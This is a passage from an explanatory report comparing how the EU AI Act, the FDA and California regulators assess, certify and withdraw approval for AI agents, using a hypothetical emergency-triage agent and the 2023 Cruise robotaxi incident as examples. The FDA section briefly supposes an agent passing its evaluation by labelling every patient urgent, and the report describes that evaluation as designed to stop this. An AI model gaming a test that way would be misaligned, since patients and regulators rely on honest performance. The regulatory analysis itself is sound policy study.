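The software company rents its model, so it has no copy of the parameters or training data to give a notified body. Under the amended Article 25, a provider and its suppliers, including suppliers of AI models, must agree in writing what information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Failure to do so can now bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. How much a notified body can learn about the model, the triage agent's most important component, will still depend on what the software company negotiated with a much larger supplier.

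If the system passes, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which identifies the system and lists any conditions on its validity. If the system fails, the body must refuse and explain why in detail. If the fault is in the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. A company that rents its model would presumably have to switch to another one. After certification, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system and may retest the certified system during these audits.

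Much of this also applies to products such as the triage agent. Under the new Article 43(3), the assessor of a medical device must examine the quality management system, use the same powers over data, tests and models, and carry out the later audits. Jacobs and colleagues pointed out that the Commission's first draft of the amendment dropped the technical checks, so for some products an assessor could have approved the company without examining its AI. The final text requires both the technical checks and the review of the quality management system. For the self-assessed uses in Annex III, however, no outside assessor checks the quality management system before or after release.

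### Terms, withdrawal and appeal

Under Article 44, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 44*, a notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for Annex I systems and four for Annex III systems. The provider can ask for repeated extensions, each up to the same length, but each one requires a reassessment. An AI agent's supplier may update it every few weeks, so the rules on changes matter more than the certificate's term. A self-assessment has no fixed term and lasts until the system changes enough to need a new one.

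If the notified body finds that a certified system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, whichever is proportionate, unless the provider corrects the fault within a deadline that the body sets. The body must give reasons for its decision. Losing the certificate does not in itself take the agent out of use, since "withdrawal" and "recall" of the system are separate measures that fall to the public authorities.

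In a single sentence, the AI Act requires that a procedure be available for appealing against notified bodies' decisions, including those on certificates already issued. It does not specify who hears the appeal, how soon it must be filed, whether a suspended certificate becomes valid again while the appeal is pending, or who may appeal. A software company that has lost its certificate has an interest in appealing, but so does a rival, or a patient who thinks the agent should never have been certified.

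An appeal against a certificate would most likely go first to the notified body that issued it. European accreditation bodies prefer to judge Annex VII assessors against ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for product certifiers. It requires a certifier to run its own appeals process and to keep the people who made the original decision from deciding the appeal. ISO/IEC also defines an appeal as coming from the person or organisation that provides the thing assessed, so a patient would have no appeal if judges read the Act the same way. After the notified body, the route to a court would depend on national law and could differ between two member states for the same certificate.

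People affected by a system can also complain or ask for an explanation. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account but need not act on it. For systems that the AI Office supervises, a complaint is enough for the Office to start using its powers, even before it opens an investigation. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected to their disadvantage by a decision based on an Annex III system has a right to a clear explanation from the deployer of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. A patient whom the agent ranked too low could request this explanation from the hospital. It would not move them up the queue or affect the certificate, but a good explanation might give them grounds for a complaint or a lawsuit. Jacobs and colleagues stress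 that the CE mark is no defence against product liability.

The 2026 amendment did not change either article's date, so both have applied since August 2026. But the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply to Annex III until December 2027, so the right to an explanation probably covers few systems before then.

### When the supplier replaces the model

Article 3, in the marked-up text of Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a "substantial modification" as a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after such a change, even if the provider sells no more copies and only the current deployer goes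 on using the system.

Article 43 also has an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

Suppose the triage agent has its certificate, and the supplier then replaces the underlying model without notice. The software company had not planned for this change, so the first condition is met. The agent's purpose is unchanged, so the remaining question is whether the change "affects" compliance. On a narrow reading, it does so only if the new model makes the agent fall short of some requirement. The company would then have to test the new model thoroughly to find out whether it needed a new assessment. On a broad reading, the change affects compliance because the company's declared accuracy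 figures, and the tests behind them, describe a model the agent no longer uses. Recital 128 of the Act supports the broad reading. It refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a change of software architecture as an example. Replacing the model is a bigger change than that in an agent whose judgement comes almost entirely from its model, so the company should expect a new assessment.

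The exception for learning systems does not help, because the triage agent isn't learning. Somebody has swapped one finished model for another.

The company might do better by planning ahead. Its technical documentation could state that it will move to the supplier's newer models whenever they pass a named test with a named score. The replacement would then be a change that the provider had "planned", and the definition in Article 3 excludes planned changes of every kind. The counter-argument is that if every planned change were already outside the definition, the special exception for learning systems would be pointless, so the lawmakers must have meant planning to count for those systems only. Neither reading is obviously wrong. A plan that gives test cases, pass marks and a fallback to the old model deserves more credit than a line reserving the right to update, because a notified body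 can actually assess it. But even a good plan cannot describe the performance of a model that nobody has trained yet. (US regulators have a fuller procedure for medical devices that change according to a plan they have already approved.)

In the full Annex VII procedure, the provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. A supplement lasts no longer than the certificate it belongs to. The new Article 43(3) does not extend this review of changes to Annex I products, so the device law's own rules on reporting changes apply to the triage agent. The provider of a self-assessed system decides for itself whether a change requires a new assessment, and it has an incentive to find the change minor.

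All of this assumes that the software company knows about the replacement. The written agreement under Article 25 should require notice of new versions, although the article does not list such notice among the required contents. A careful company would pay for a fixed version of the model and decide for itself when to switch to a new one.

A hospital that sets a general office agent to rank emergency patients also becomes the provider under the Act and must complete the whole assessment. The original developer must then provide documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its agent must not be turned into a high-risk system. One line in the terms of use may be enough, and many developers will surely include one.

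### When the notified body loses its own standing

A member state can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation of a body that issues certificates if the body no longer meets the requirements or neglects its duties. If the state fails to act, the Commission can do so under Article 37, as DATUREX reproduces it. The body must tell its customers within 10 days. The national authority that designated the body has three months to report on the effect on its certificates, and must make the body suspend or withdraw any it should not have issued.

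The other certificates do not fall automatically. Their fate depends on what happened to the designation, under the rules of Article 36, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36 Changes to Notifications* sets out in full:

- **Suspended or restricted.** The certificates stay valid if the authority confirms within a month that they pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and gives a timetable for putting the body right. They also stay valid if the body issues nothing new in the meantime and either it or a qualified substitute keeps watch over the existing certificates. The provider has three months to confirm a substitute in writing.
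- **Withdrawn.** The certificates last nine more months, and only if the authority in the provider's country confirms that the systems are safe and another notified body takes immediate responsibility and finishes its own assessment within 12 months. The authority can extend the nine months in steps of three, up to 12 months in total.
- **Given up voluntarily.** A body that plans to stop must warn its customers a year ahead. Its certificates can run for nine months after it closes if another body has agreed in writing to take over, and that body must complete a full assessment before the nine months are up.

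These rules protect providers from losing their market overnight through someone else's fault. They also seem fair to patients, since a wrongly issued certificate gets no grace period. However, they depend heavily on another body being available to take over. A medical device company may find one, but the provider of a biometric system could lose a sound certificate if its market has only two or three assessors and all are fully booked.

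### The position in late 2026

None of the high-risk rules apply yet. They were to take effect on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products, but the amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Commission's proposal would have started the transition period only once the Commission confirmed that standards and compliance tools were ready. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates.

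It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the Act. Accreditation means that a national accreditation body has confirmed an assessor's competence. Designation is a separate decision by a public authority, which then notifies the Commission and the other member states, and only a body that has been designated and notified may carry out the legal assessment, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains. In March 2026, BSI (2026) announced temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation council for the three kinds of biometric system, and its competitor DEKRA announced a Dutch accreditation the same month. By mid-October, neither had announced designation, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

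BSI launched its biometric scheme that month anyway, as a pilot. The pilot follows the Annex VII procedure, with a review of the documentation, the quality management system and, where applicable, the model and its data. Until BSI is designated, the result helps a company prepare for the legal assessment but does not replace it. The two schemes BSI launched alongside the pilot are private certificates outside the Act. A buyer could easily miss that the pilot does not replace the legal assessment, because BSI's sales page, *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments*, offers "Accredited CE certification" and does not mention designation.

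The official standards are late too. In July, BSI announced one on quality management, EN 18286, in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), and promised that it would give a presumption of conformity with the Act. BSI's webinar slides from the same week described it as only a potential avenue. EN 18286 covers the company's procedures, not the requirements for the AI system itself, so it alone would not let a biometric provider skip the notified body.

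Assessment bodies are also designated by type of technology, and agents don't fit clearly into one type. Under the codes in the new Annex XIV, a body can apply to assess "generative AI systems, including AI systems based on general-purpose AI models". A different code covers emerging technologies that no other code covers, "including Agentic AI". The triage agent runs on a general-purpose language model and also takes actions by itself, so it could fall under either code. A cautious assessor will want both codes before assessing an agent, which may further reduce the number of available assessors.

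Defenders of the delay can cite the late standards, late national authorities and higher-than-expected compliance costs listed in the amendment's recitals. According to the recitals, there will be no loss of protection. There is good evidence that preparations were late. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most member states behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that the association of medical notified bodies warned in October 2025 of a shortage of assessors that could "massively hinder" regulation. The original Act already allowed bodies designated under product laws to assess the AI in those products if they met certain requirements. The amendment keeps this rule but requires them to apply for AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. Biometric systems have no such bodies, so a legal duty to obtain a certificate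 that nobody may issue would have been a ban.

The argument for delaying the rules is strongest for biometrics and products. Hiring, education and the other self-assessed uses don't need a notified body, so a shortage of notified bodies cannot explain the delay for those uses. The missing standards and authorities can explain some of it, though a company can check its own documentation without either.

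Article 111's treatment of systems already on the market is more fiercely disputed. The rules apply to a system first sold before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the recitals, once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling others of the same type and model without extra certification, as long as the design stays the same. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

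*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) collects the objections raised while the amendment was still under negotiation. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision a loophole that creates an incentive to rush the riskiest systems to market, since those carry the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said that a hiring system on sale before December 2027, for example, might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, expected that a large share of high-risk systems would never have to comply. By his group's count, 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business and 16% were with NGOs.

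The exemption was in the Act from the start, but the amendment extended the period for using it by 16 months for Annex III systems and 24 months for products. The principle is reasonable, since companies that sold a lawful product should not have to withdraw it because the law changed, and product laws such as the one for medical devices still apply to it. But the critics seem right about the effect, because a lack of assessors justifies assessing old systems later, but not leaving them unassessed forever.

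The loophole may close by itself for AI agents, because few keep the same design for long. That depends on the meaning of "significant changes in their designs", a phrase that Article 3 does not define and that is not the same as "substantial modification". If the triage agent were on sale by late 2027 and its supplier replaced the model in 2028, the software company could argue that only a component had changed, not the design. A provider that wanted to keep its exemption would have a reason to leave an old model in place, even when a better one was available.

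## United States: medical AI and changes approved in advance

In the United States, the software company would take its triage agent to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. American law is clearer than the AI Act about planned changes, because a developer can have them authorised together with the device.

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to MedTech Dive. Most of them read images. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) reports 331 authorisations in 2025 and found that radiology accounted for 76.5% of all records since 1995. The FDA's experience with AI therefore comes mainly from tools that mark something on a scan and leave the decision to a doctor.

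### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) and class III (high), and the class largely determines the regulatory route. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) grouped the 903 AI devices on the FDA's public list at the end of August 2024 by route. Two were exempt from review, and the rest divided as follows.

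| Route | When it applies | What the developer must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to that device | 877 (97.1%) |
| De Novo request | No similar device exists, and the risk is low or moderate | Safety and effectiveness on the device's own evidence | 22 (2.4%) |
| Premarket approval | The device is in class III | Safety and effectiveness, normally with clinical trials | 2 (0.2%) |

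The 510(k) route is named after a section of the device law. The developer picks a device already on the market, called the predicate, and shows that the new one has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. The law does not require the developer to try the new device on patients first. For an image-reading tool, the evidence is often a test on stored scans that doctors have already read.

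A developer with no predicate can make a De Novo request. If the FDA grants it, the device can serve as the predicate for later ones. The first triage agent might have to take this route, and developers of competing agents could then get clearance by comparing their agents with it.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, object that clearing devices by comparison passes gaps in the evidence from one device to the next. If tool C is cleared by comparison with tool B, and B by comparison with A, weak evidence for A weakens the case for all three. Windecker and colleagues add that the rules do not stop a developer from using a predicate that its maker has recalled.

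On every route, the developer designs, runs and pays for the tests, and pays the FDA a fee to review the results. For 437 of the 903 devices, the developer could have used an FDA-accredited outside reviewer, although the FDA still makes the final decision.

Windecker and colleagues also found that the public summaries of 505 devices (55.9%) reported a clinical performance study, which tests how well the device works on patients or their data. The summaries of 218 devices stated that there was no such study, and those of 180 gave no information. Only 53 of the 505 studies were clearly prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data, and 12 of those were randomised. For 259 of the studies, the summary did not give the design. FDA reviewers see more than the public does, so these figures measure disclosure better than they measure testing, but a hospital choosing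 a product has only the public summary.

Stored scans are a reasonable way to test a tool that marks suspected fractures, because a scan would look the same whether or not the tool existed. The triage agent's questions shape the conversation, so stored records would be a poor way to test it. They cannot show what the agent does when a patient stops answering.

Clearances and premarket approvals normally have no expiry date and remain in force until the developer makes a large enough change or the FDA intervenes. By contrast, a notified body's certificate under the EU's AI Act lasts at most four or five years. Tinglong Dai, who studies medical AI at Johns Hopkins University, wants either human studies before release or "approvals that expire" unless the evidence shows that the product works, as quoted in Optometry Times (2025).

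### The change plan

A developer normally has to file a new submission to change a device significantly, as McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. This works badly for AI tools, which developers improve by retraining them on new data, perhaps several times a year. To address this, the FDA lets developers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and the method for testing them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and if it accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission.

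The FDA authorised the first plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022. That law, *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a developer cannot get an unready product cleared by promising to improve it. A cleared device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changed versions and may require the developer to notify the agency if the device does not work as intended.

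The law also limits how far changes can spread from one product to another. Competitors may use only the originally authorised version, not one changed under the plan, as the predicate (the starting point) for their own clearance.

The current guidance for AI devices is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers all three routes. A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. A separate draft, FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, would extend these plans to devices without AI.

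### Retraining an image-reading tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that marks suspected collapsed lungs on adult chest X-rays. It trained the tool on images from four hospitals and wants to retrain it every year on images from new ones, because scanners and patients differ between hospitals.

According to the summary of the FDA's draft in Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), the description must list each change separately and in detail, with the reason for it. For example, the company could write that it will retrain the same model with images from additional hospitals, without changing the kind of patient, the type of X-ray or the form of the output. "We will improve the model from time to time" would be too vague.

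The modification protocol contains the methods and the pass marks, which the company must set before it sees any results. It might state that three radiologists will label the images without seeing the tool's output, and that the test images will come from hospitals that supplied no training data. It might also require the new version to find at least 90% of collapsed lungs, measured at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, and cap the rate of false alarms. The protocol also covers the release, what the company will tell users and how it will monitor the new version.

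The impact assessment weighs the benefits of the change against its risks. Retraining could make the tool better at the new hospitals but worse at the original four. To reduce that risk, the company could test every new version on images from the original hospitals and keep the old version ready to reinstall.

After a year, the company tests the retrained tool on 400 X-rays that show a collapsed lung. The tool finds 376 of them, or 94%. The lower end of the interval is about 91%, so the new version passes, and the company releases it without asking the FDA. If the tool had found 368, or 92%, the lower end would have been about 89%, and the company would have had to keep the old version.

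The result for all 400 X-rays shows little about smaller groups within them. Suppose 40 came from one newly added hospital, and the tool found 36 of those. Its success rate there could be as low as 76%, so the company has shown very little about how well the tool works at that hospital. The December 2024 version of the guidance, as reproduced by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, refers to safety and effectiveness "across the intended use populations". A good protocol would therefore set a pass mark for each important group and require enough images to test it.

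If the company also wanted to sell the tool for children, it would have to make a new submission, even if it used the same training program and test method. Children are a new patient population, and according to a summary by The FDA Group, another consultancy, the draft guidance for all devices lists new patient populations as a type of change that does not belong in a plan.

The draft also excludes changes that address safety issues or recalls. If a hospital reported that the tool misses collapsed lungs in patients with pacemakers, the company might want to retrain it on more X-rays of such patients. The engineers would do the same work as in the yearly retraining, but the change would fall outside the plan because it repairs a safety fault. There is a good argument for the exclusion, since the FDA should hear about a dangerous fault directly rather than discover it in a routine update.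 But the exclusion could also delay the repair, an objection that one commenter quoted in NTIA's report raised against licensing.

The triage agent is harder to plan for because the software company cannot describe the supplier's next model in advance. The company would face the same problem under the AI Act. RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance* lists specificity among the FDA's principles for deciding whether a change qualifies, and a promise to adopt any new model that passes a test may not be specific enough.

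### What recalls reveal

Researchers have used recalls to check whether the FDA's initial review catches faults. In a recall, a manufacturer removes a device or corrects it, often by fixing its software, so a recalled tool may stay on the market.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events, mostly because of diagnostic or measurement errors. Of those events, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, which the researchers say is about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. That figure counts events, and some devices had many recalls; 96.6% of devices had no recall in their first year.

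The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, which made 53.2% of the devices but had 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push these companies to launch quickly. Another possibility is that large companies have more customers, who find more faults.

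Hardware may partly explain the finding on validation. Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type, clearance year and medical specialty, but not for whether a device was pure software. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of software-only devices.

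Ren and colleagues followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time manufacturers had recalled 43, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. The unadjusted recall rates were 2.6% for devices with a clinical study, 7.8% for those without one and 7.2% for those whose summary gave no information. After adjusting for hardware and other features, the researchers estimated that missing information raised the risk of recall by a factor of 1.39, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52. That interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect. They still count missing information as a risk factor, because they required only an 80% probability that the effect was real.

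Together, the two studies make it plausible, but do not prove, that untested devices fail more often. Both depend on what developers disclose, and both miss faults that nobody noticed. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, and had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022.

Abulibdeh and colleagues asked instead how many devices researchers had tested for their effect on patients. Among 1,357 devices authorised up to December 2025, they could link only 34 to a registered trial. Three of those trials had a main outcome such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy. In radiology, they found trials for three of 1,059 devices.

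This count is probably too low, because the researchers identified trials through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed any trial the summaries did not mention. They also accept that a lack of published evidence does not prove that the FDA's oversight was poor. A tool that measures the size of a heart chamber may not need a trial that measures survival. The triage agent would need one much more, because it changes how long people wait for a doctor.

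### How the FDA learns of failures

Manufacturers must report serious harm and malfunctions to the FDA, and doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries and found nothing on 826 of the 903 AI devices, including 22 of the 43 that were recalled. Their search by product name may have missed some reports, but recalls often came without any earlier public warning.

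This may be because AI errors are hard to see. A nurse notices when a pump breaks, but when an image-reading tool misses a tumour, the result looks like a normal scan and the doctor has no reason to report anything. If the triage agent ranked a patient too low and the patient got worse in the waiting room, staff might well blame the long queue.

Manufacturers start most recalls voluntarily. The FDA can order one if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. It can also ban a device, or since 2022 one particular use of it, if the device presents an "unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury", in the words of the U.S. Code. If a better label could remove the risk, the FDA must first give the manufacturer a chance to change it. In urgent cases a proposed ban can take effect at once, with an informal hearing afterwards. Recalls can take a long time to close. Lee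 and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recalls they studied were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

The FDA has a harder time withdrawing the authorisation itself when a device was cleared rather than approved. It can withdraw a premarket approval after offering a hearing. But in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had wrongly reversed its decision to give a knee implant 510(k) clearance, and should have used the formal procedure to move the device into a stricter class.

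### Who can challenge a decision

A developer whose application fails has 30 days to ask for a review by a more senior FDA official. The FDA must give its reasons for the refusal and normally decides the review within 45 days, or within 30 days of a meeting if the developer asks for one. The developer can also go to a federal appeals court. This procedure is much more specific than the AI Act's single sentence on appeals. In practice, many developers would add data and apply again, or switch from the 510(k) route to a De Novo request.

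Patients have no comparable recourse when the FDA clears a device. A patient whom the triage agent ranked too low could report the harm to MAUDE or file a citizen petition, a formal request for FDA action that the agency can deny. To challenge the clearance in court, the patient would first have to show a personal injury that the court could remedy. A hospital that regrets buying the agent is in much the same position.

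A patient can sue the manufacturer for damages, but this is hardest when the device went through premarket approval, the strictest route. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that premarket approval blocks most injury claims under state law, whereas a 510(k) clearance usually does not.

### Generative AI and agents

The FDA has no special rules for generative AI or for agents. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that it says is neither draft guidance nor policy. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the discussion paper attracted hundreds of comments. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington's lawyers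 warn that formal guidance could take months or years.

In the paper, the FDA would grade a device by what it does, from giving information to acting without supervision, and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives examples from the paper, in which an agent that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The triage agent would rank as high risk, because it reorders the queue itself and a mistake can kill a patient. The FDA would also count sending everyone to the emergency department as a harm, so an agent couldn't pass by calling every patient urgent.

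The proposed evaluation resembles the training of a doctor. Developers would first test the finished device, not just the model inside it, on up to ten skills. One skill is specific to agents: whether they plan within safe limits, notice errors in their tools and stop for human approval before doing anything irreversible. Developers would then seek "clinical confirmation", which could range from a test on old records to a more demanding prospective trial. Shadow deployment falls between these, with the device running on real patients but staff not seeing its output. The triage agent could rank patients for a month while nurses ran the queue as usual, and the hospital could then compare the agent's rankings with the nurses' decisions.

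The FDA has not decided how much extra scrutiny agents need. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency is asking whether agents need additional evaluation because they act in several steps, use outside tools and leave less room for human review. Covington's lawyers point out that some agents may not count as medical devices, and that the FDA's paper does not specify which ones do.

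Sources also disagree on whether any generative device has been cleared. A spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive in September that none had. Innolitics counts UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, which uses a language model to talk to patients while a fixed protocol makes the decisions. Both can be right, depending on whether "generative" refers to the part that talks or the part that decides. A chest X-ray detector cleared in September 2026 is similarly ambiguous. It runs on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, but it only marks abnormalities, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

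Several tools that draft radiology reports have "breakthrough" status, most recently one described in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). This status gets a tool faster attention from the FDA but is not permission to sell it. A pilot programme called TEMPO lets companies collect data from real patients without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent. The FDA still does not review consumer chatbots that people ask for medical advice.

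The FDA makes the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the whole product, even if another company supplies the model. It asks how manufacturers should detect a supplier's update, and suggests contracts and technical controls. Innolitics proposes rerunning a fixed test every night. The FDA also suggests that a model developer could describe its model once in a confidential "master file", which the FDA could consult whenever a device maker relies on that model. Filing would be voluntary, unlike the supplier agreements that the AI Act requires, and a large model developer has little to gain from it.

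In its most important proposal, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports the idea, arguing that monitoring can catch faults that no study before release could predict. It sells services to device makers and says openly that the change would save them money, but the argument is sound. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that much will change, because the FDA has suggested such a trade before and has been reluctant to make it. She adds that the monitoring may need new legal powers.

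Such a trade could work if developers had to measure performance actively, for example by repeating the original tests and having independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, both of which the FDA mentions. It would be reckless if monitoring meant waiting for reports to reach MAUDE.

### Does a change plan let a system drift?

The main objection to change plans is that a device can gradually become very different from the one the FDA reviewed. The FDA reviews in advance how each update will be tested, but it does not have to approve the updated device before release. After five retrainings, doctors may be using a version that no regulator has examined.

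How serious this is depends on which version the protocol compares each update with. Suppose each new version may find 1 percentage point fewer collapsed lungs than the last. After ten updates, the tool could have lost 10 points, although every update passed. If the protocol instead compares each version with the one that the FDA cleared, the total loss can't exceed 1 point. The law lets the FDA set performance requirements but does not specify which version to use for comparison, so the reviewers need to check.

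Testing more versions also raises the chance that an inadequate one passes by luck. In the example above, a version that truly finds only 90% of collapsed lungs has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. If the company tests 20 such versions, each on new images, the chance that at least one passes rises to as much as 40%. Reusing the same images would be worse, because engineers would gradually tune the tool to them.

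Defenders of change plans can reply that freezing the device does not keep it safe either. Windecker and colleagues describe how performance can change when patients or scanners change, even if the software stays the same. A tool that never learns from new hospitals may become less accurate at all of them. Without a plan, a developer must either file a new submission for each improvement or leave a worse version in use. A plan also requires the developer to commit to pass marks before seeing the results, which keeps it from choosing whichever test the new version happens to pass.

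This seems the better argument for narrow tools. An image-reading tool gives one kind of answer to one kind of question, so a fixed test can cover most of what matters if it compares each version with the original. The triage agent talks to patients, uses tools and changes a queue. A new model could score the same on urgency levels but behave quite differently when a patient is confused or a record fails to load, and a protocol can check only the situations its writers thought of. HLTH (2026) reports that the FDA is exploring ways for developers of generative devices to define some model updates in advance. It would be sensible to start with updates the developer controls, and to require a new review when a supplier replaces the whole model.

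A change plan also does not address a decline in performance that happens without an update, because its tests are triggered only when the developer makes a change. There is no good evidence yet on whether plans make devices safer. None of the recall studies compares devices with a plan to devices without one.

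## California: permits for driverless cars and the suspension of Cruise

California can stop a company's driverless cars immediately, whereas the FDA can find it hard to withdraw a clearance. In October 2023 the state stopped Cruise's, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Driverless cars are AI agents that have driven tens of millions of miles since their approval, so it is possible to check how much the tests before launch could have shown.

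### Two authorities and a ladder of permits

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which also licenses human drivers, decides whether a company may run driverless cars on public roads. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates companies that carry passengers for money. CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19144*, on an application from Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent, Alphabet, required an active DMV permit and a plan for minimising the risk to passengers.

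The California DMV grants permits in steps. The table covers ordinary cars and follows the DMV's current rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which it adopted in April 2026.

| Step | What the company may do | Main evidence | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Test with a trained person in the driver's seat, without fares | Tests under controlled conditions; description of the safety case | Two years, renewable |
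| Driverless testing | Test with an empty driver's seat, without fares | 50,000 miles with a safety driver; crash, hard-braking and failure reports; safety case | Two years, renewable |
| Deployment | Offer the cars commercially | 50,000 driverless test miles; crash, hard-braking and breakdown reports; safety case | No expiry |
| Paid passenger service (CPUC) | Charge the public for rides | Passenger safety plan | Needs an active DMV permit |

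Trucks need 500,000 miles at each testing stage, and the company can drive up to 400,000 of them in other states.

A safety case is the company's structured argument, with evidence, that its driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident or injury. It must cover how the company tests the software, how remote staff help a stuck car, and what happens after a crash. The DMV receives a description of the safety case and may consult outside experts about it.

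Under the rules, the company, not the DMV, tests the cars. The company also counts the miles and signs its reports under penalty of perjury. It certifies that the cars will obey traffic law, that they cannot drive themselves outside the approved conditions, and that it has concluded from its own tests that they are safe. The DMV can ask for more information, and it approves a complete application if it is satisfied from the evidence that the risk is not unreasonable.

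The rules require at least 50,000 miles of testing but set no maximum crash rate, so a company whose cars crashed during the test could still qualify if it explained the crashes well enough. Unlike a notified body, the DMV does not compete for the company's business, but its $3,275 application fee won't pay for much independent testing.

By June 2026, 36 companies had a permit to test with a safety driver, six had received one for driverless testing, and three had received one for driverless deployment, according to a background paper for a legislative hearing, California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The paper notes that the previous rules, from 2018, did not require companies to drive a set number of miles before moving from one permit to the next. The California DMV granted deployment permits to Cruise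 and Waymo under those rules (California DMV, 2021).

### The Cruise case

In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked the CPUC to refuse Waymo permission to operate commercially throughout the city. It cited emergency calls about robotaxis that had stopped in traffic, some for hours. The CPUC authorised both Waymo and Cruise anyway in August, which allowed Cruise to run a paid service around the clock.

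Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV could suspend or revoke a permit but had no milder legal tool, so it negotiated with Cruise, which voluntarily halved its fleet.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath it and dragged her 20 feet. The software presumably tried to pull over because moving out of traffic after a collision is usually sensible.

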